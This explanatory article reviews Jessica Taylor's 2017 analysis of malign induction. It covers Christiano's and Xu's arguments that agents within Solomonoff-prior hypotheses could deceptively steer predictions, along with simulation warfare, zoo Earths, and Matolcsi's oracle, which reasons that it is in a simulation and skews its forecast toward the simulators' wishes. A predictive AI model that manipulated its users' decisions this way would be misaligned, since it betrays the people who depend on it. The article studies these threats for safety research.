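# Jessica Taylor's 2017 analysis of problems with making induction benign

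## The universal prior and the use Taylor imagined for it

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when a forecaster uses past weather to predict tomorrow's. Its most general mathematical treatment uses the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, who set out the theory in 1964. The universal prior is a probability distribution over strings of bits. It sums over all computer programs, giving longer programs less weight. Anyone who could calculate with it could predict well any sequence that a program can generate.

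In early 2017 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, asked whether people could safely act on such a predictor's output. Her short forum post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, concerns inductors, systems that take in a sequence of observations and assign probabilities to what comes next. An inductor is malign, as the term is used here, if agents within its hypotheses can steer its important predictions for their own ends, and benign if they cannot. A hypothesis can contain agents because it is a whole program, and a program can simulate a world with inhabitants. Paul Christiano had already argued that the universal prior is malign. Taylor went through possible repairs and looked for where each one fails.

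### From programs to predictions

The universal prior requires a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, reading it as a string of bits and printing bits as output. If a string of bits records a sensor's readings so far, every program whose output begins with that string is a candidate explanation of what produced the readings.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the weighting of these candidates to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the observations, so every program gets some weight. William of Ockham preferred simple hypotheses, so the weight falls with description length, the number of bits it takes to write the hypothesis as a program. A program of n bits gets the weight 2^(−n), and each extra bit halves it. The same number has a physical reading. If someone feeds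 the machine random bits by tossing a fair coin, 2^(−n) is the chance of tossing that exact program. The universal probability of a string x is then the chance that a machine fed on coin tosses prints something that begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that p would no longer print x if any bits were cut from its end. Without that condition, the same program would count many times, each time with different unused bits added to its end.

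Prediction is a matter of division. After the observations x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 stands for x followed by a 1. In practice this means throwing out every program that the observations contradict, keeping the relative weights of the rest, and adding up the weights on each side. (Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 can sum to slightly less than one.)

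A toy machine with just three programs is enough to see how this works.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 000000… |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 010101… |
| C | 7 bits | 1/128 | 0101, then 1s for ever |

Suppose the first bit is 0. All three programs fit, with weights in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1. Only A outputs 0 as its second bit, so the probability of another 0 is 16/21, or about 76%. The second bit is actually 1, which eliminates A. After 0101, B and C remain, with weights in the ratio 4 : 1, so the fifth bit has an 80% probability of being 0 and a 20% probability of being 1.

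B and C printed the same four bits, so the observations don't change the ratio between them. It is still 4 to 1, set entirely by the two-bit difference in their lengths, and would be the same if they had agreed for a million bits. Much of the argument over malign priors concerns pairs of programs like these, which have agreed on everything so far but produce different outputs from a chosen moment.

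The real prior has infinitely many programs and also covers hypotheses that give only probabilities. Summing over deterministic programs is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to mixing all the probabilistic hypotheses a program can express, each weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest description. Rathmanner and Hutter use this to show that if the process generating the observations has a description of K bits, the predictions deviate from the true probabilities by a total of at most K × ln 2, about 0.69K, however long the sequence runs. The process need not be typical. According to *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, the predictions eventually converge on the truth even if an adversary picks the program to make prediction hard. But the bound limits only the total deviation, so a few predictions can still be very bad, and these can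 occur at any time, including when a lot depends on them.

Nobody can run this predictor, because the sum has infinitely many terms and there is no general way to tell whether a program that has not yet printed x ever will. A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but its users can never know how close the approximation is. The program lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine, since different machines encode programs differently. Theorists therefore treat the universal prior as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

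### Why anyone would want to predict a person

A powerful AI system needs an objective, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people want in every case. In the MIRI research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) say that doing this by hand appears impossible. A system that learns its objective from data may learn goals that resemble the intended ones but differ from them in cases nobody has yet encountered.

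A cautious system could stop and consult a person whenever its training leaves the right action unclear. Taylor and colleagues extend this idea to the system's whole objective, which is to do "what a trusted human would have done" with some time to think. Following Christiano, they argue that a system which optimized this objective correctly would cause nothing worse than the trusted person would have caused with the same capabilities. The claim is modest, since trusted people make mistakes, but the objective replaces the problem of defining good outcomes with a factual question about what somebody would do.

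The agenda opens with the example of a system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators would approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, and disapprove of one that spread robotic laboratories and badly damaged the biosphere. A forecast of what a careful person would conclude about each plan after long study could be used to distinguish them. Nobody would have to list in advance everything that makes a plan bad, or wait for the study to be done.

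Taylor and colleagues saw several obstacles. A badly formalized version of the objective might reward a system for operating on the trusted person's brain to find out what they would have done. Imitating an engineer who designs a new type of jet engine might require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and building that model could be harder than training a system to design the engine. The training methods of the time also had limits. In one, a second system tries to distinguish the imitator's answers from a human's. If that second system can judge grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to write grammatical answers.

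An ideal inductor would get past the last two of these, because it needs no second system as a judge and has no shortage of computing power. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that every physical system we know of is computable. If people are computable too, the programs in the universal prior include full models of the engineer. The ideal therefore seems a natural place to look for a safe way of predicting humans, even though nobody can build it. The agenda gives another reason to study it. Taylor and colleagues reject, as long-term solutions, methods that work only because a system happens not to know some discoverable fact or cannot think of a certain strategy. A method that is safe only while the predictor is weak would fail that test, and one way to check for this is to reason about a predictor without limits. They also wanted guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after some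 period, which is far more than a bound on total error provides.

### The sealed room

In Taylor's scenario, humans use the universal prior to make an important prediction that influences what they do. They build an inductor, give it a string of bits from a sensor, and ask it to predict the next bits. Those next bits will come from a person in a sealed room who thinks for a year, and the first string contains enough information to infer this. The humans will feed the person's bits into the inductor when the year is over, but they ask for the prediction well before then, and so find out early what the person will say.

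In the notation above, the inductor assigns each possible message y the probability M(xy) / M(x). The humans could draw a message from this distribution one bit at a time, adding each bit to the string before drawing the next. Taylor leaves such details open. She also doesn't explain the seal, though its natural purpose is to prevent a person from learning of the forecast and changing their answer because of it.

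The timing matters more. Programs that lead to quite different messages may all fit x perfectly, as B and C did in the toy example, and the bits that would distinguish them arrive at the end of the year, after the humans have acted. An inductor that soon recovers from its errors is of little use to the humans, because they rely on one prediction made before any correction.

Taylor writes that this "probably isn't the best way to use an inductor" but that it makes a good demonstration. The objections in the rest of her post apply wherever people let an inductor's output decide something that agents inside its hypotheses might care about, regardless of the room or year used in the example.

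If the universal prior is malign, better prediction does not remove the danger. Alignment researchers call a system outer aligned if fully achieving its stated objective would do what people wanted, and inner aligned if it is really pursuing that objective rather than secretly pursuing another. A malign prior can look like a failure of inner alignment, because people wanted an unbiased predictor and got one that turned out to have aims of its own. However, optimal performance on a prediction objective should require something like Bayesian inference on the universal prior. If that inference is itself malign, a system can achieve its designers' objective optimally and still be unsafe. On this reading the failure is one of outer alignment, and training the system to predict better only brings it closer to the malign inference.

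A "perfect" prediction here means the best forecast by the standard of the prior, given x, and it can still differ from what the person goes on to say. A forecast that always matched the person's words would be as trustworthy as the person.

### The origin of the post and Taylor's later view

Taylor published the post on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical discussion of the kind of theory MIRI worked on. MIRI (2017) did not include it among the forum's new items in its February newsletter, but listed it first among the research updates in its March newsletter, under the shortened title "Some Problems with Making Induction Benign". MIRI posted the March newsletter on its blog on 15 March 2017, so Taylor's post probably dates from the weeks just before. Taylor credits conversations with "Scott, Critch, and Paul". Critch is Andrew Critch, a MIRI research fellow who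 had just begun a two-year stint at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Paul is Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Scott is most likely Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher and a regular on the forum.

The March newsletter also carried a talk by Taylor on the 2016 AAMLS agenda. She was officially its lead, but in a personal retrospective published on 1 June 2017, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, she wrote that she had mostly done other things. One of them was "the benign induction problem and weird philosophy related to it". She dates this work to January and February 2016 but must have meant 2017, because the entry comes after one for November and December 2016, and she places her first thoughts about the agenda around March 2016.

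By June she had come to believe that the essential problems of AI safety are both mathematically and philosophically hard. She calls them philosophically hard because researchers' present ideas about them are too confused to simply formalize. She singles out benign induction, bounded logical uncertainty (how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical claims) and environmental goals (how to give a system aims about the world itself instead of its sensor readings).

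Taylor's main reason is her own experience working on these problems. After thinking about them for a significant time, she noticed that she did not expect to find a satisfying solution, meaning a particular design with a proof that gives high confidence it will work. She found it hard to imagine even the premises or conclusion of such a proof. She concluded that researchers would need to make large changes to their basic concepts before they could pick the right problems to formalize.

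Taylor presented this judgement as her own, not MIRI's, after about two months of work on benign induction. It does not show that the problem has no solution. She compared the problem with logical uncertainty, where she and her colleagues had recently succeeded. She recalls that even before they found their method, it was possible to believe that some approach would work in the limit of unbounded time. She had no similar picture of what success would look like for benign induction.

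## How agents inside simple programs could capture a prediction

Taylor's post starts from an argument Christiano published in 2016 about consequentialists, which in this literature means agents that act to bring about what they prefer. These agents evolve inside hypotheses whose programs run whole universes, without anyone writing them into the predictor. Some of them find a reason to influence the people who use the predictor.

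### From a short program to a chosen answer

Some universes can be simulated with very little code. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. At each tick, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented these rules in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. The universal prior ignores running time, so a program loses no weight for running trillions of years before it prints anything. Christiano expects life to appear somewhere in a large, lawful universe that runs for long enough, and some of that life to become intelligent and spread.

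To be a hypothesis about a string of bits, the program also needs an output channel, a rule for reading bits out of the universe. The rule might be to print the state of one cell every thousand ticks. Xu gives a deliberately clumsy example from our own universe, a rule that starts in the year 2100 and every hour prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. Anyone who could move the iron would control the output, but the rule takes many bits to write, so that control would bring little influence. Agents who understood their own physics could look for channels with shorter descriptions, such as cells close to the pattern their universe began with, and could write to many channels at once.

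The agents would also need to know what to write. If they find that their universe has a short program, they can infer that this program carries weight in the universal prior, and that anyone who relies on the prior is partly relying on them. They look for worlds where somebody is about to use the prior for an important decision, as in Taylor's sealed room. They work out x, the sensor readings that the humans will feed in, and write x into their channel, followed by a message of their own choosing.

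Two programs now fit x perfectly. One runs our universe, reads the sensor, and then prints what the person in the room says. The other runs the agents' universe and reads their channel. As with programs B and C in the toy example, their relative weight depends only on their lengths. If the agents' program is 10 bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight of the other, and the inductor gives the agents' message a probability of about 99.9%. If it is 10 bits longer, the probability is about 0.1%.

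Xu argues that a program can predict well and then deceive without being longer than one that only predicts well, because the deception isn't written into the code. The code contains some physics and an output channel, and the agents come up with the deception themselves. But if only one such civilization in a thousand would choose to do this, the hypothesis needs about 10 more bits to pick out a universe where one does.

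John Wentworth raised a different objection in a review of Xu's post. He argued that Solomonoff induction converges on the truth in any computable world, so agents who distort its predictions should eventually lose their weight. Christiano replied that the agents can save their distortions for important decisions on which nobody gets feedback. In the sealed-room case, feedback comes too late to help.

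### The anthropic update

Christiano uses the anthropic update to explain why the agents' program should be the shorter one. This update is the advantage a hypothesis gains by taking into account that x is the input to an inductor with a particular prior, and that an important decision depends on the result.

The honest program needs many bits to single out one sensor from everything in the universe it could read, including dust clouds and the insides of stars. The agents consider only the strings that people feed to inductors before important decisions. They have no reason to imitate the inside of a star, because nobody will act on a forecast of it.

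A simplified count shows what this is worth. Suppose that a program could read from any of M places, all equally hard to describe, and that N of them supply an inductor on which an important decision depends. Picking out one sensor costs the honest program log₂ M bits. Agents who divide their efforts evenly among the N sensors give each a share of 1/N, which costs log₂ N bits. The saving is log₂(M/N), or about 50 bits if one place in a quadrillion matters. Against this stand C, the bits needed to describe a channel the agents control, and D, the bits for the chance that they don't bother. If the two universes are equally simple, the agents' program outweighs the honest one when

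log₂(M/N) > C + D.

The saving depends on how rare important uses of the inductor are. If nearly every place a program could read supplied an inductor that was being used for something important, M/N would be close to 1 and the agents would save almost nothing. They do best against someone who happens to find a perfect predictor and uses it once, for a decision with enormous consequences.

Christiano's own version is more general. Let q be the distribution of strings that reach inductors used for important decisions, weighted by importance, and let h be any other distribution. On strings drawn from q, the average logarithmic score of q exceeds that of h by

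Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / h(x)],

which is never negative. So if agents imitate q, their program gains weight on average as the data come in, compared with any fixed rival. The average runs over all the important users, however. At one particular sensor, a program written for that sensor predicts better, which is why the agents still have to pay log₂ N bits in the simplified count.

Taylor notes that plain Solomonoff induction cannot make this update for itself. It weighs programs only by their length and their fit with x, so a user cannot enter the fact that an inductor is reading the string. The readings in x may well contain evidence that humans have built an inductor, but both programs reproduce x exactly, so this evidence doesn't favour either. The information can affect the prediction only through a hypothesis that already uses it, and the agents supply one. Taylor adds that sufficiently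 large convolutional neural networks have the same problem, since they too can simulate the Game of Life. She first considers fixing it with naturalized induction, in which the system treats itself as part of the world it is predicting.

### Putting numbers on it

The agents can also exploit the choice of programming language. Program lengths depend on the universal machine, so each civilization can concentrate on users whose machine gives that civilization's universe a short description. Xu guesses at the size of this advantage and of several other quantities.

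| Quantity | Xu's guess | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users whose language suits the agents | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | gain of 20 to 30 |
| Share of decisions that are important | 1 in 1,000 | gain of 10 |
| A universe with agents and a channel they control | 10 to 1,000 bytes | cost of 80 to 8,000 |
| Information in x about the prior, the language and the decision | at least a megabyte | about 8 million |

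The low end of the third row comes from the Game of Life. Xu allows about 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life, and 2 for the channel, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits.

The same set of guesses can support a conclusion for or against the agents' program, depending on which gain is used. The language and importance gains come to 30 to 40 bits. The universe in the table that requires the fewest bits needs 80, so the agents' program is at least 40 bits short, or odds of about a trillion to one against it. If the gain is the megabyte instead, the agents have a thousand times as many bits as the universe that requires the most.

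Neither comparison is quite fair. The honest program also has to run a universe with life in it, so it needs the 80 to 8,000 bits too. The megabyte overstates the agents' advantage. Xu reasons that any program that fits the data must be at least that long, which leaves about a million bytes to specify a universe whose agents care about this particular decision. But if our physics is simple, much of what a sensor records follows from the physical laws and a pointer to the right place, so the honest program doesn't have to spell it out. The agents' program also needs as many bits as the honest program to distinguish this decision from other important ones. Xu acknowledges "some cart-horse issues" with the estimate. The arithmetic illustrates the argument, but it rests on guesses, and nobody has worked out these lengths for a real universal machine.

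Xu suggests trying to remove the language gain by choosing the universal machine at random, using very precise historical data, so that the agents would have to simulate that history in detail to learn which language to exploit. This might protect the humans from most civilizations. But it wouldn't stop one with enough computing power to run the simulation, and civilizations that coordinated could cover many languages between them.

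Civilizations with opposite aims might also push a prediction in opposite directions. The effects could then cancel, and none of them would have much reason to try. Xu thinks it more likely that the simplest interested universe dominates any given decision, because a program's weight falls so steeply with its length. Even if a hundred were evenly matched, each could act with a probability of 1%, a loss of under 7 bits, and hope to be the only one acting. This requires all hundred to follow the arrangement without ever meeting, and Xu relies on contested ideas in decision theory to explain why they would.

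### What the inhabitants could know

The plan seems to require the agents to know how a program would read their universe, and critics object that they can't. In the usual formal setup, a program prints to a write-only tape. Nothing on the tape affects the universe, so the inhabitants can't find out by experiment which cells the program prints, or whether it prints anything at all. And for every program that prints a live cell as 1, a matching one prints it as 0, so an agent who wants the next bit to be a 1 apparently has no reason to do one thing rather than its opposite.

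Christiano argues that the agents don't need to know which rule reads their universe's output, as long as they have good odds of influencing what it reads. The people who built the humans' sensor didn't consider how a program running our universe might print its contents, yet the honest hypothesis depends on a rule that happens to read from that sensor. Most possible rules print rubbish. Among the few that print something coherent, Christiano thinks far more read something a determined civilization could arrange than read one ordinary camera. Such a civilization could encode its message in the highest-energy events in the universe, build a quadrillion copies of the recording, or move clumps of matter the size of stars. He concedes, however, that the agents come late in the history of a crowded universe, where any one thing is harder to pick out.

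The symmetry between 0 and 1 hinders the agents less than it first appears to. A rule that swaps the two digits inverts the agents' entire string, including the copy of x, so its program fails to match the observations and is eliminated. This leaves only the rules that read the string as the agents intended. The swap halves the weight of both the agents' hypothesis and the honest one.

The critics also have a point about motive. If the inhabitants believe that somebody is running their universe only because its output has matched real data so far, a deliberate error might end their world, and most of them would surely rather not risk it. Christiano instead has in mind agents who use channels that have not yet printed anything, in a universe that nobody is running. People elsewhere are reasoning about the universal prior, and so about what such agents would do. These agents face no threat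 of being switched off, but they have less reason to act, because their choice matters only if that distant reasoning tracks it closely. Christiano expects many people to disagree with him on this point.

Another objection is that the anthropic update doesn't require agents. A short program could generate the strings that people feed to inductors before important decisions, weight them by the prior, and continue each one without manipulating the prediction. It would have the same advantage as the agents' program. If it were also shorter, most of the weight would go to a benign hypothesis.

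Christiano doubts that it would be, because the program would have to contain a description of the universal prior. In a simple language, even a basic interpreter for that same language is much longer than the programs for the simplest universes that can support life. The agents' program doesn't need to include such a description, because the agents can work it out by studying. His critics answer that a universe where creatures can evolve and compute needs complicated rules of its own, and that steering those creatures towards this unusual project also takes a significant number of bits. Nobody has written either program, so both sides are estimating the lengths.

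### Users of a prior that nobody can compute

The agents have weight in the universal prior, but they can't simulate a person who uses it, because the prior is uncomputable and the agents live inside a program. They could simulate people who use an approximation, but people with limited time will want one that favours fast programs. The agents would have little weight in such an approximation, because a program that runs a whole universe before it prints a single useful bit is extremely slow. Any good approximation also includes the agents' own universe, so they would have to simulate that too, and a simulation of one's own universe always lags behind the original.

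The best reply is that people often predict processes they could not carry out. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals the officials will trust, and use those signals, without building copies of the government and the other nine experts. A chess program that assumes random moves deep in its search tree can still choose good moves near the top. Similarly, the agents might use abstract reasoning to work out which worlds contain important inductors, without running a simulation.

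That reply shows only that the task isn't ruled out in principle, and the argument needs more than that. The agents have to get a long string x exactly right, and they have to reason about a prior that contains approximations of itself, where a small error at one level could become a large one further up. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), ideal priors based on different universal machines come to agree as data accumulate, but computable approximations do not always converge. Agents who study one approximation may therefore learn little about the one a particular user has.

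David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, avoids the difficulty by leaving out the universal prior. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humans ask it whether their president would approve, ten years later, of having gone to war with an alien neighbour or of having accepted its territorial demands. Ordinary reasoning favours war. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at a pivotal moment takes little compute, and that a few civilizations could run millions of such simulations for every real case. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It then estimates what the simulators are likely to want, decides that they favour the aliens, and expects them to show it an approving president if the humans give way. It therefore predicts approval for giving way, and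 the humans lose their territory.

This oracle can be an ordinary program, so the uncomputability objection no longer applies. But Matolcsi's argument requires the oracle to believe that it is in a simulation and to reliably guess the values of civilizations it has never observed.

### A sceptic's partial change of mind

The most recent entry on *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate last edited in February 2026, is *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* by Cole Wyeth (2025), a former sceptic. He had thought that the universal prior was simply a sound way to reason, so if it gave serious weight to the idea that simulators might interfere, people should too, and there would be no real attack.

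Conversations at a conference, especially with Sam Eisenstat, persuaded Wyeth that the Solomonoff prior contains a real mistake. People know that whatever is predicting their world is also part of it. Solomonoff induction does not assume this from the start, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to place the observations in a robot or a brain instead of a dust cloud. Wyeth thinks agents could exploit those unnecessary bits. He now considers the argument not obviously flawed, though he stops short of accepting it.

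Wyeth calls the agents' universe Adversaria and lists many requirements. It must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late moment may take too many bits. Xu is less concerned about this, since some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A program could also start printing only when a rare pattern appears, which would give the inhabitants as long as they liked to prepare. Adversaria's people must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and have plenty of spare computing power to do it. They may have to coordinate with rival civilizations, though none of them can compute the prior they are all trying to influence other universes through. Our universe must be computable, and preferably simple, or Adversaria would need far more simulations to include it. The predictor in our universe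 must also be able to reason about Adversaria.

Capturing a prediction also gets harder for the agents over time. Fewer than 2^k moments have descriptions shorter than k bits, so moments that are easy to single out become rarer as history goes on. Each one that passes without interference lowers the weight of the hypothesis that interference is coming. Wyeth doesn't find this very reassuring, because description lengths grow so slowly that the threat could influence predictions for many years, particularly around important events. He still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he is unsure whether the question matters for alignment or is purely academic.

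## Predictors that know they are part of the world

Taylor's first fix is a naturalized variant of Solomonoff induction that would make the anthropic update itself, so outside agents would gain nothing by making it first. She then argues that aliens could attack the new predictor in a different way.

### Giving the predictor a place in the world

Rob Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* presents this kind of induction as the open problem of finding a reasoning method that treats the reasoner, its data and its hypotheses as physical things like any others. A Cartesian inductor instead assumes a strict boundary between itself and its environment. The standard example is Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses describe a stream of observations and don't have to mention a machine that receives the stream.

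Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, explained the problem with Cartesian hypotheses in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, not what a camera will record, so a Cartesian hypothesis needs both the laws and bridge rules that translate the state of the physical world into observations. These bridge rules are long and messy, even though the laws may be short.

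In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, turning every pixel black. A physicist would dismiss the idea that a constant of nature changes whenever this camera goes dark, because the laws of physics would then have to single out one camera. To a Cartesian inductor, the idea is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, since "all pixels black" is one of the simplest events in a stream of pixels.

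Kosoy traces the malign prior to the same source. The agents' hypothesis needs only a short bridge rule, because they can write to something as easy to describe as their equivalent of electron spins. If this saves 100 bits, the hypothesis's prior weight rises by a factor of about 10^30. If Kosoy is right, the danger extends beyond the universal prior to any sufficiently powerful predictor that favours simple hypotheses and states them from its own point of view.

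The remedy is to describe the world from outside and give the agent a way to find itself there. The agent knows its own source code, so it can search each candidate universe for places where that code is running and check which inputs the code receives. The universe remains a candidate if those inputs match the agent's observations. The agent can ignore any universe where its code doesn't run.

A commenter on Taylor's post proposed a simpler version that keeps the usual complexity penalty but barely penalizes hypotheses for referring to the agent's source code. This makes "find the place in spacetime where this code exists" a short instruction. The commenter would also consider similarly reducing the penalty for using models of physics or the bridge rules themselves.

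In the earlier simplified count, the honest program would then only have to specify one of the places where that code runs, rather than one of all M. This removes most of the agents' advantage of log₂(M/N) bits, while their other disadvantages remain.

Kosoy and Appel developed the idea into a formal theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result over the set. This lets it act sensibly in a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe fully, and a world that contains the agent must be that complicated. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations a hypothetical universe runs, and therefore where the agent is in it.

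One drawback of the theory is its principle that running an extra computation can never make things worse by the agent's standards. An agent that follows this principle could not want to prevent a simulation of somebody suffering, although most people would.

Kosoy also hopes that reasoners who describe the world from outside would have to agree with each other, but had not proved this conjecture at the time of the interview. By Aumann's agreement theorem, two reasoners who start from the same prior and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. Cartesian reasoners don't share a prior, because each one's prior is written from its own viewpoint. An AI that reasons this way can therefore become convinced that it is in a simulation when its users, who have seen the same evidence, have no reason to think so.

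### Simulation warfare

A naturalized inductor works out where in the world it might be, and aliens can influence its answer by adding places where it could be. Taylor imagines civilizations that devote some of their resources to guessing the humans' sensor readings, x, and to building their own naturalized inductors. They feed x to each inductor, followed by a message that would let them take over the humans' system if the humans' inductor predicted it. The message might, for example, manipulate its readers.

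If enough civilizations do this, most inductors in the universe that have received x will then receive a message from aliens. The humans' inductor cannot determine from x which of these inductors it is. It will predict an alien message with high probability under what Taylor calls "reasonable anthropic theories", which are theories of how to reason about which of many similar observers one is. She calls this simulation warfare.

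In this attack, the aliens change the facts so that an inductor that counts its own copies correctly makes a prediction that harms its users. The attack doesn't depend on the aliens having a shorter program or on any mistake in the induction. The aliens can also live in the same universe as the humans. They don't have to simulate an uncomputable prior, and they can build a naturalized inductor if humans can.

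They do have to be good at guessing x. Suppose that there are a million alien copies for every natural Earth, that a natural Earth produces x with probability p, and that a copy does so with probability q. Among the inductors that have received x, the expected ratio of copies to originals is then

1,000,000 × q / p.

If the aliens' copies vary in the same way that natural Earths do, q equals p and the ratio stays at a million, so the aliens don't need to know which x one particular planet will produce. But small errors in their model of natural Earths add up over the whole string. A loss of 20 bits makes q about a million times smaller than p and cancels the advantage. A megabyte of sensor readings contains about eight million bits, so the copies would have to be extremely accurate.

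### Zoo Earths

Perhaps an inductor could recognize that simulated humans are not real and leave them out of the count. Taylor replies that the aliens could use real planets, which this test would not exclude. They could fill some of the many galaxies with zoo Earths, planets that resemble those on which life evolves naturally. Real people on a zoo Earth would build an inductor and seal a person in a room for a year, and the aliens would use nanobots to influence what that person says. On most physical Earths, the inductor would then receive bits chosen by aliens whenever an important decision depends on them.

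Zoo Earths are also a problem for the source-code proposal, because an agent that searches the universe for its own code will find it running in the zoos too, with the right inputs. Kosoy's conjecture about agreement would not help much either. Zoo Earths contain as many human populations as inductors, so people who knew about the zoos would have as much reason as their inductor to think they were in one.

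Wei Dai later used a similar picture to defend Christiano's argument about the ordinary universal prior, in a passage that Wyeth quotes. Dai assumes two deterministic universes with the same laws of physics, P. In one of them people on a planet rely on the universal prior. In the other, a civilization has spread through its universe and can run a trillion simulations of that planet. For simplicity, Dai treats each simulation as a full-scale physical reconstruction with hidden nanobots. The shortest programs for the two cases have roughly these lengths:

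real planet: K(P) + K(starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to the planet)

reconstruction: K(P) + K(aliens' starting conditions | P) + K(pointer to the reconstruction)

Here K is the length of the shortest description, and the bar means "given". The laws take the same number of bits in both, and Dai sees no reason for the other terms to differ much. The second program doesn't have to describe the nanobots or the aliens' plans, because these develop as the universe runs. Each reconstruction should therefore have about the same weight as the real planet. A trillion of them together have about a trillion times that weight, an advantage of about 40 bits.

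This requires civilizations at the planet's stage of development to be fairly likely to build such reconstructions later. Dai thinks the number of reconstructions would more than make up for the civilizations that build none. If each civilization that builds them makes a trillion, the advantage would vanish only when fewer than about one civilization in a trillion builds any.

Dai accepts the strange consequence that people on the real planet who trusted the prior should constantly expect departures from physics, perhaps in many directions at once. Uneventful experience would normally count against this expectation, but the aliens can stop a reconstruction some time after interfering with it and use the same resources to start another from an untouched history. There are therefore always new reconstructions that fit everything observed so far. Wyeth answers that the expectation should still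 fade, though slowly, because moments that are easy to single out become rarer.

Dai's calculation compares programs that print a stream of observations, so it doesn't apply directly to a naturalized inductor. But it implies that the aliens could capture a Cartesian inductor by building a great many copies, without finding a shorter bridge rule.

### Weighting by influence

The people of a natural Earth might go on to settle a large part of the universe, while those of a zoo Earth have only what the aliens allow them. Taylor therefore considers importance weighting, which gives more weight to inductors whose decisions influence more of the universe.

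Suppose again that there are a million zoo Earths for each natural one, and that all the zoos reproduce x correctly and receive the same message. Suppose also that the decision on a natural Earth affects the future of 10 billion stars, and the decision on a zoo Earth affects the future of only one star.

| How Earths are weighted | Weight of the natural Earth | Total weight of the zoos | Probability of the aliens' message |
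|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 1 million | 99.9999% |
| By actual influence | 10 billion | 1 million | 0.01% |
| By a mistaken measure of influence | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 99% |

In the last row, the aliens have found a region of space that is worthless but that the measure treats as valuable. They give each zoo's inhabitants control of a part that the measure counts as a million stars. The aliens lose nothing they care about and regain control of the prediction.

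A smaller error would be enough. The two sides are equal if the measure counts each zoo as 10,000 stars, or as only 10 stars if there are a billion zoos. The measure also has to be accurate everywhere, because the aliens can look for its worst mistake and build their zoos to exploit it.

Taylor gives the example of regions that differ in how habitable they are for humans. An inductor near a more habitable region should receive more weight. But people would normally use induction to discover which regions are habitable, and here the designers must supply the measure before the inductor has learned anything. Taylor compares this to acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate bargain by reasoning about what the others would do. Bargaining with aliens this way is risky for anyone who doesn't yet know which parts of space they value. She was pessimistic about getting the measure right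 in advance, and reports that Christiano was too.

### Leaving the weights to an agent's preferences

The commenter who proposed short references to source code didn't think anyone had to write the measure by hand. The commenter argued that if aliens have made copies of a person on Earth, and the copies will see something quite different in the next hour, it is rational for that person to take seriously the possibility of seeing it too. But if the person's choices matter much more on the natural Earth, they should still act as if they were there. An agent will do this automatically if it chooses actions for their consequences and has the correct utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is.

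With the figures in the table, an agent that counts all Earths equally is 99.9999% sure that it is in a zoo. Suppose one of its options would improve things by one unit per star if it is on the natural Earth, and make them worse by one unit per star if it is in a zoo. The option would gain 10 billion units on the natural Earth and lose one million across all million zoos, so the agent takes it, even though it expects to regret it.

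The commenter pointed out that this only moves the problem, because the utility function has to come from somewhere. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what a human teacher wants from what the teacher does. It relies on predictions about the teacher, so aliens who can corrupt those predictions can also corrupt the utility function. Another participant in the thread agreed that the method only pushes the problem to another level.

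This is a serious difficulty for Taylor's scenario because such a repair requires people to start with the correct utility function, which the prediction was supposed to help them find.

Readers of Christiano's argument had a similar exchange about updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that would be best across all the situations it might be in, without first deciding which is most likely. If most copies of an agent live in simulations but the few outside have far more influence, then under the theory the agent should act for the benefit of those few. This works if the agent already knows what it values. But if it is still learning from humans, the simulators could still convince it that its teachers only look human and in fact share the simulators' values.

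One participant objected that simulators can tamper only with the agents they simulate, so an agent in the real world that ignored all simulation hypotheses would learn from real humans and come to no harm. The participant withdrew the objection after realizing that someone would have to formally define which hypotheses to ignore. Zoo Earths make this harder, because a rule against simulations would not exclude them.

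### The argument without Solomonoff induction

Matolcsi, whose example involved an oracle that advised humans to surrender territory, claims that Christiano's argument doesn't need Solomonoff induction. In a finite universe, simulators only have to run more copies of the oracle than there are originals. This makes his version of the argument closer to simulation warfare than to a contest between short programs.

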